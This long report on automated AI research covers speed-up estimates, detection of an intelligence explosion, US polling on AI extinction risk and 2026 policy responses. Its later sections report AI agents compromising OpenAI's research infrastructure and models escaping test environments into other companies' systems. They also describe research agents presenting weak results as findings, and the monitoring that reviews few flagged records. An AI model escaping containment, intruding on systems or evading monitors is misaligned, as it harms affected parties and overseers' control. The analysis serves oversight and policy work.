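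They first estimated how many researchers a company could run if AI matched human experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per task gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way.

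A workforce of that size would not guarantee an explosion, because the remaining discoveries get harder to make. Chan and colleagues use a number, r, to compare how fast better AI adds research labour with how fast ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In an earlier study, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but for two of the three, the plausible range extended well below 1.

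According to the paper's calculation, which uses the averages from that study, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth at today's pace would take five weeks. With these figures, the formula above gives a run of 18.75 months, with 6.3 months left after four doublings. This is slightly less alarming than the result from the invented numbers in the illustration.

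The calculation counts time only from the point when AI does all the research, so the years before then are lead time. It also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Past estimates of r may be too high, because computing power grew while software improved, and some gains credited to clever ideas may have depended on bigger machines. Or they may be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Economists have tested equations of this type on growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether the equations hold at the speed of an intelligence explosion.

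Chan and colleagues concluded that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

### What the indicators show

Several groups now publish measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects many of them for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes work inside the company, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks an index that combines many benchmarks.

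| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code that AI wrote | low single digits, January 2025 | over 90%, November 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research work that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Days of AI work per day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation | below 1, before June 2026 | 5.7, November 2026 |
| Pace of improvement of Anthropic's models on well-defined tasks | 1, up to October 2025 | about 2, October 2026 |
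| Growth rate of Epoch AI's index | 1, before April 2024 | 1.9, since April 2024 |

The most striking of these figures is the rise from 1 to 26 per cent in the share of Anthropic's research work that AI leads while people supervise from a distance. The work was rated on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90 per cent of it had reached at least the middle level, at which AI does large parts of a job while people direct it closely. Pistillo and colleagues give the starting figure as under 1 per cent in February, whereas Chan and colleagues give 1 per cent in March, but the rise is large either way.

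Two figures are a poor basis for a forecast, however. A straight line through them reaches 100 per cent in November 2027, and an exponential curve reaches it in October 2026. But people at the leading companies were still choosing the main research directions in November 2026.

AI's share of the work also doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration could therefore come at the end, after a long period in which automation spread but progress sped up only modestly. Anthropic has reported that its AI sessions spend around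 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond, which gives the company a strong reason to take people out of the process.

OpenAI has also reported rapid change alongside continued dependence on people. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments after attendance at such sessions fell. But people still had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output.

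METR measured progress more directly and found that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. Its staff spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 times the earlier pace, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls from 2 to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

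Even a clear acceleration may have a cause other than AI doing more of the research. Epoch AI's index began growing faster in April 2024, when AI did far less of the research than it does now. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to training in which models learn from their own successes and failures.

It can also be hard to say when a trend changed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's graph of its models' capabilities. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the trend broke at the release of Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it broke one model later, at Opus 4.6. Much of that difference comes from a single new model, Mythos Preview, and one model is far too little evidence to estimate f.

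Asking staff does not solve the problem. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that an employee survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

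Experts also disagree about how much a given gain in productivity would speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed among its staff. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that a fivefold speed-up in the work would be enough. If staff really were four times as productive, the doubling would be very close by Redwood's estimate but a long way off by Anthropic's.

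### Two camps and the same evidence

This disagreement came up at a private workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held for researchers, officials and forecasters in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that most participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected fast progress to extremely advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off below human ability in some important respects.

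The participants had four different views of how automation proceeds. AI might speed research up by 20 per cent, then tenfold, then a hundredfold, as each gain helps to produce the next. Automation might spread just as widely but yield too few new results to sustain itself. AI might take over coding and experiments while the remaining human tasks limit the overall pace. Or people might keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. In all four, AI writes a growing share of the code at first, so a graph of AI-written code can't show which view is right.

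Each camp could also explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. In 2025 AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard, which a sceptic could take as a sign of limited intelligence. Someone expecting fast progress could reply that the models only needed better software tools. When AI mastered new research tasks, the sceptic could answer that these were the easiest to specify and check, and that progress on them only meant reaching the next obstacle sooner. Both replies are reasonable, and either might be right.

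The most informative evidence may also come last. Toner and colleagues describe the work of AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, having ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. AI can't fully automate research until it can do the work at the top, so data about that work might appear only shortly before full automation. They concluded that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

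They still thought measurement was worthwhile, and suggested tracking how quickly AI moves from each stage to the next, how long a task it can complete, and whether human researchers keep finding new work to do. These measures could narrow the disagreement even if they never settle it. A government that saw AI move from coding to choosing experiments within a year would have useful evidence, although a determined sceptic could still wait for the next stage.

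### Models that outsiders cannot see

Companies usually put new models to work on their own research before releasing them. If those models speed up that research, the public may see nothing unusual until much later. Toner and colleagues describe a possible future in which an enormous acceleration happens in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start acting in the outside world.

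The delay matters more as progress gets faster. Suppose the company in the illustration releases each model four months after starting to use it. After 15.2 months, staff can see that capability has doubled four times, and they have 4.8 months left. People who can judge only from public models get the same evidence four months later, when less than a month is left.

Clymer and colleagues think the spread of automation is unlikely to surprise AI developers but could surprise governments. In 2025, the American and British government institutes that test AI assessed models only before public release and had no way to track what companies were using internally. Field and her colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

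Staff may also see less of what AI is doing than one would expect. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people therefore read at most about one in a million of all the records. Employees would surely notice that AI was doing most of the work, but they might not know what it was doing, or whether it had begun to shape its successors in ways nobody had asked for.

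Outside checks take time too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The review was published 16 weeks later, on 5 November. That was fast for an outside review with access to private data, and the wait did no harm, but 16 weeks would have used up three-quarters of the 4.8 months in the illustration.

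Anthropic removed most of the evidence about acceleration that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is a convenient reason for secrecy, but it is also real, because detailed proof that a method speeds up research would help rivals copy it. A company could show the evidence privately to officials, but the public and most scientists would then have to trust those officials. Toner and colleagues add that strict reporting laws could backfire, since companies' lawyers might stop the informal conversations from which some officials now learn a good deal.

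### Bottlenecks and rejected papers

There may be no explosion to detect. A shortage of computing power is perhaps the most likely thing to prevent one. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, and a million AI researchers would have to share the chips that exist. Chan and colleagues accept that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone cannot set off an explosion. Small experiments need less computing power, but they may reveal little about what works in a very large model. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever in August 2026, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown, so AI agents can't account for the whole increase.

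Data could run short as well. The amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can practise mathematics and programming on problems whose answers a computer can check, but in biology they may have to wait for cells to grow.

Having good research ideas and recognising bad ones may be the hardest part of research to automate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with "shadow evaluations". They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so that an AI agent could not look up the findings. They gave the agent the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 worth of access to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, additional computing power and the open internet. The original researchers then graded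 the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They spent less than half their budget for model access and stopped with hours left.

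The agents also made poor use of good advice. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats when they needed to redesign the study. They also ignored explicit length limits, so neither paper would have qualified for the conference even if the science had been good.

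This is strong evidence about the systems tested, because people who had spent months on the same questions judged the results. Kirgis and colleagues got similar failures when they repeated one of the experiments with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software around it. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. Companies have since released several stronger models, which have not obviously closed the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a test published on 17 November, in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met its standard for employees.

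The failures show that AI was not yet ready to run research by itself, but an intelligence explosion might not require AI that can write good conference papers. Much of the work inside an AI company is improving something measurable, such as training cost or a test score, and AI already does well at such tasks. Chan and colleagues also cite research in which AI was better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which ideas would work.

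People could meanwhile supply the judgement that agents lack. If choosing directions and recognising failures makes up a tenth of the work and people keep doing it, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to tenfold. That limit would prevent runaway acceleration, but a decade of progress in a year would still be far too fast for a legislature. If judgement is half of the work, the limit is twofold, which is about the speed-up METR estimated for Anthropic in October. Nobody has measured the share, and it will change as AI takes over the easier tasks.

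### Acting without certainty

The AI Act was a slow response, but governments and companies can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, much of Europe closed its schools within two weeks. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions.

Quick measures may not have the intended effect, though. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers used the chips for other models instead, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. An order to stop work on one dangerous model could therefore take effect within days but hardly slow the company.

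Chan and colleagues recommend doing the slow work beforehand, so that governments only have to activate a plan once the evidence arrives. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving and who makes the important decisions. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Governments could prepare limits on how fast capabilities may rise, and agree with data centre operators on ways to pause particular kinds of research. Some automated research could be restricted to isolated networks. They also propose emergency plans, exercises that simulate an explosion, and methods for checking that other countries are keeping to an agreement.

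A government could use such powers to slow every company except its favourite, and delay would postpone medical treatments as well as dangers. Collingridge advised people who must decide in ignorance to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, a pause that expires unless somebody renews it is better than a permanent ban.

Somebody still has to choose when a plan takes effect. In the illustration, a rule that applied automatically after two doublings would leave 9.8 months to respond, twice as long as a rule that waited for four. But after two doublings, the run would be less than two months ahead of ordinary steady growth, so the rule would sometimes stop research when no explosion was coming.

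## Is the public paying attention?

An elected government that stops AI research before anyone is sure of an intelligence explosion will have to defend the decision to voters. Most Americans now tell pollsters that they worry about AI threatening human survival, but that may not make them ready to listen. People can hear of a danger without fearing it, fear it but care more about the price of food, or care a great deal without understanding how it would come about.

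### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

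Paul Christiano's statement may have surprised specialists more, because he was known for expecting AI to advance gradually enough for people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to help reduce that risk. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent seemed a reasonable estimate of the risk of human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. At the end of the month, Hinton and 21 others published their paper on automated AI research.

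Many people must have seen at least one of these warnings. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts the audience for Coxon's posts at 100 million. If that number comes from X's counter, it includes people who scrolled past and counts some people more than once. It also doesn't measure how long anyone kept thinking about what they had read.

People can be concerned about AI without thinking about it much. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published it. Only about half of respondents had thought about AI's long-term effects on society with any frequency, but a majority were concerned about them.

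### How much fear?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of American adults were very concerned, and another 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents.

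At least 40 per cent of Americans (73 − 33) are therefore concerned about human survival without seeing autonomous AI as the greater threat. Many of them may be picturing a dictator or a terrorist with a powerful tool, rather than the loss of control that Christiano described. That fear is sensible, because an intelligence explosion could give somebody such a tool.

Other pollsters have worded the question about extinction differently. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) discusses a survey that YouGov ran for Yahoo News, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll for Politico. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll by the magazine The Argument. YouGov also ran its own poll about AI in 2023 and asked about technology in general in early 2026.

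| Poll | Sample (US) | Question, paraphrased | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 46% very or somewhat |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov, 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | How concerned are you that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | 41% very or somewhat |
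| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | adults | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |

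Two of these polls asked how likely extinction was. One got 53 per cent and the other, about eight months later, got 27. Nothing obvious happened in those months to halve the fear. The difference probably comes from who answered, which answers they could choose from and what the pollsters had asked just before. A single poll is therefore a poor measure of how many people expect extinction, though repeating the same question can show whether the number is going up.

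Polls that ask how "concerned" people are can also be hard to interpret. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that the word combines how likely people think an outcome is with how bad it would be. Someone who sees a 1 per cent chance of extinction could reasonably tell one pollster that she is very concerned and another that extinction is unlikely.

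The answers aren't always logically consistent either. AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. Yet fewer people expressed concern about "a technology" in 2026 than about AI in 2023. The more likely explanation seems to be that naming AI reminds many people of a fear they don't otherwise have in mind, though concern may also have fallen between those years.

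The word "could" also matters in Politico's question. Seventeen per cent of respondents called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Some presumably meant that it will, while others may have meant only that it would be able to, as nuclear weapons are.

The answers a survey offers can change its result by more than ten points. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that only 39 per cent answered "more harm than good", but Gallup also let people say that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52 per cent did.

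### Agreement costs nothing

People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when agreeing has no consequences for them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* presents an advocacy group's June 2026 poll, which asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed with various safety measures. Eighty-six per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but hardly anyone has a reason to object to an off switch in the abstract.

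Support for a pause shrinks as pollsters offer more alternatives. Just under two-thirds of respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that AI was safe. When Politico made people choose between pausing and continuing, 48 per cent chose to pause and 31 per cent to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Another 47 per cent preferred to slow development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

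These polls differ in date and wording, so they don't measure the decline precisely. The decline still suggests that much of the support for a pause is support for more caution. That preference looks solid. Quinnipiac's respondents backed independent safety standards by 86 per cent to 9, even if the standards slowed development, though that burden would fall mainly on AI companies.

### Six per cent

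AI has low salience, meaning that it weighs little in people's priorities. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of registered voters thought AI would probably make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25 per cent of voters thought AI would probably cause extinction but did not put it in their top two.

That leaves about 2 per cent of all voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it. Among everybody else, about one in eighteen ranked AI highly (4 out of 73). Going by these figures, which are rough because the published percentages are rounded, voters who believed that AI will probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority. Most of the 6 per cent must have cared about AI for some other reason.

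Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver in Minnesota said his main worry was an endless train of self-driving trucks on Interstate 35. When YouGov asked about technology's dangers in early 2026, 84 per cent were concerned about misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy, about twice as many as were concerned about the end of the human race.

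AI is also only one of several causes of extinction that people consider likely. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes. Nuclear war was chosen by 55 per cent, climate change by 34 per cent and a pandemic by 26 per cent. Most of those who chose nuclear war probably wouldn't rank it among their top two issues.

People also seem to think AI is more dangerous to others than to themselves. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40 per cent of Americans rated generative AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 23 per cent rated it that risky for themselves. The gap makes sense for unemployment or fraud, which harm only some people. Extinction would kill everyone, so respondents either had other risks in mind or hadn't thought through what extinction would mean for them.

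Voters who expect extinction in eighty years can still reasonably rank AI below more urgent concerns, such as rent due on Friday. The Argument's poll also came three months before Coxon resigned, so its 6 per cent figure may be out of date.

### Did September change people's minds?

Long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare, according to Our World in Data. Answers to the few questions that pollsters have repeated suggest that people's general view of AI had worsened well before September and then changed little. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share of Americans who said AI would do more harm than good was already 55 per cent in March, 11 points higher than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The share was 53 per cent after the warnings.

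Opinion about the pace of AI looks just as steady. In February, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders report that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults called its development "too fast" in an AP-NORC poll held from 24 to 28 September. The two polls used different wording and answer options, which could hide a small change in opinion but probably not a large one.

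Gallup's longer series gives little support to talk of a growing revolt. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then returned to 39 per cent in 2026. In Pew Research Center (2026), the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose only from 50 to 52 per cent between June 2025 and June 2026.

Views of AI's dangers seem to have shifted. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern among Americans in a poll from 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reached a similar conclusion about Britain in the week after the warnings. The shift may have had little to do with extinction, and it may not have changed anyone's habits. By late October, Britons were especially worried about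 privacy and trust, and half of them used AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

National averages can also hide different trends among groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among American liberals rose from 42 to 61 per cent between 2023 and September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

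Opinion about the speed of AI progress may also have become more partisan. Around the start of June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the September AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so some of the widening may be an artefact. But President Trump was publicly opposing a slowdown by September, and voters often follow their party's leader on subjects they haven't thought much about.

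Who gives a warning may also matter. In its first round of research, Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, told people that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The September warnings came from similar people.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly is a better way to find out who changed their minds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned the same 1,241 adults about AI in late winter and again in summer 2026. Another round of interviews with them would show whether the September warnings persuaded anyone new or only alarmed people who were already worried.

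### How people think it would happen

The danger that Christiano and the September paper described depends on AI improving quickly, and most people don't expect it to. In its survey, Bryson Gillette distinguished "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled professionals, from "superhuman" AI. It told respondents that many researchers thought AI might go from the first to the second in only months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement. Respondents expected superhuman AI to arrive much later than expert-level AI, and few thought one would quickly lead to the other.

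People who doubt that superhuman AI will soon follow expert-level AI may be right, since many academics doubt it too. But they will also expect plenty of time to deal with superhuman AI after expert-level AI arrives, so a politician could share the public's fear of superintelligence and still see no need to act soon.

Pollsters rarely ask about AI improving itself, but this survey did. It asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop each kind of AI. For expert-level AI, 59 per cent said that systems improving without human permission were a good reason. That was the lowest figure for the six risks listed, but the highest was only 64 per cent. For superhuman AI, 64 per cent said that systems improving beyond human intervention were a good reason, and 66 per cent said the same of human extinction.

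People who give nearly the same answer about every risk on a list may be expressing general unease rather than judging each risk separately. The survey also gave everyone a 16-question quiz on what AI could already do, which provides a way to check. The 24 per cent with high scores distinguished between the risks. Among them, 79 per cent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but only 66 per cent thought the same of changes to human society and values. Among the 15 per cent with low scores, between 48 and 52 per cent thought each risk was a good reason.

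People who know more about AI seem to worry more, and more selectively. Still, the public's knowledge had gaps that matter for this subject. Just under half correctly judged whether AI could deceive people, and fewer correctly judged whether it could act to stop people from shutting it down.

A quiz measures people's knowledge of AI better than asking them how much they know. Gallup found that 70 per cent of Americans considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 per cent in 2024. But Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which covers a survey of 5,154 adults that summer, quotes a researcher who said that using AI appears to raise confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge". In Bryson Gillette's survey, people who called themselves advanced or expert tended to have views like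 those of the low scorers. Forty-six per cent of them supported unrestricted development, compared with 39 per cent of low scorers. Some of the self-described experts work in the industry, so they may know things the quiz didn't cover, or have an interest in AI development continuing.

### Indifference or delegation?

The quarter of voters who "don't care", according to the title of Jain's article, may be leaving AI to people who understand it. Airline passengers care about safety, but they don't rank aircraft maintenance among the country's top issues because they expect engineers and inspectors to take care of it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, the most popular answers to who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI were scientific organisations and government regulators. The companies developing it came fourth.

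People can use a technology they fear without being hypocritical. SmarterArticles emphasizes that 85 per cent of chatbot users in the Yahoo News survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, but one person who gave up chatbots would lose that help without measurably reducing the risk of extinction.

Delegation is reasonable only if there is someone trustworthy to delegate to, and Americans doubt there is. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither political party on AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. People can apparently believe AI leaders' warnings without trusting those leaders to act on them. In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

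This looks more like resignation than the calm of an airline passenger. The truck driver from Minnesota, who brought up the *Terminator* films himself, told Ortutay and Sanders: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A pollster could distinguish the two attitudes by asking people who is responsible for preventing an AI disaster and whether they are doing the job. People who have delegated the problem should be able to name who is responsible, and should be angry if they learn that nobody is dealing with it.

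Politicians may not need voters to understand an intelligence explosion before they act. Engagious found that people supported all six safety policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But support that doesn't affect anyone's vote gives politicians little reason to take on a powerful industry. The AI issue that did reach major races in the 2026 midterm elections was data centres, which directly affect the people who live near them.

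In a conversation about The Argument's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter more to voters. Jain compared this to abortion, where polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. The same poll offers some support for the idea that exposure to AI makes voters care more about it. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. An intelligence explosion would start with the automation of a few thousand research jobs inside AI companies, which hardly any voters hold.

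## Have governments and AI companies acted on the warnings?

Governments and companies can act on a danger before voters demand it, and some began to in 2026. In February the dangers of AI hardly registered in the White House and Congress, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Four months later the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and by the end of November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for limits on AI development. But much of this activity was about who could use new models and whether those models might hack into other people's computers, and much less was about AI taking over AI research.

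### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

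The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the ability to pause later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some signers went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody would stop alone, so people had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive".

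Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprints a rough count from the first evening that compares signatures with each company's number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Those shares are small, but people had only had a day to sign, and the employee totals presumably include salespeople and accountants. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than employees in general. Elon Musk's xAI was the one large American developer conspicuously missing.

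OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help with work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the same need. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

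Nate Soares thought the signers had been far too mild. He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about whether it had a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapsing. He also complained that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but defends it, because people who disagree about the danger could all sign. But the ambiguity also lets a politician endorse the letter without committing to very much.

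The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, soon tried to make the request more precise. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), published in August, proposed deciding beforehand which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, and at what level. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers into safety work, or into helping people make more use of existing AI. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The institute found empirical support for the claim that companies are approaching full automation, but thought the case that this is dangerous, and that pacing is the answer, depended more on argument than on measurement.

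### Pauses that the companies chose

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic then found that its models had also got into real systems during tests, and Meta reported similar escapes. Nolan reports that Hugging Face, one of the companies affected, detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. This delay is discouraging for anyone relying on developers to notice when their systems misbehave.

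These incidents were warning shots, and the companies responded. Fortune (2026) reported that both said they would pause some evaluations while they added safeguards. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many experiments on a new model called Astra.

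OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. By November, the company was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

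OpenAI says these changes brought great cost and delays. However, pausing some work slows a company less than it seems to, because researchers can use the freed chips for other work, as they mostly did when OpenAI restricted Astra.

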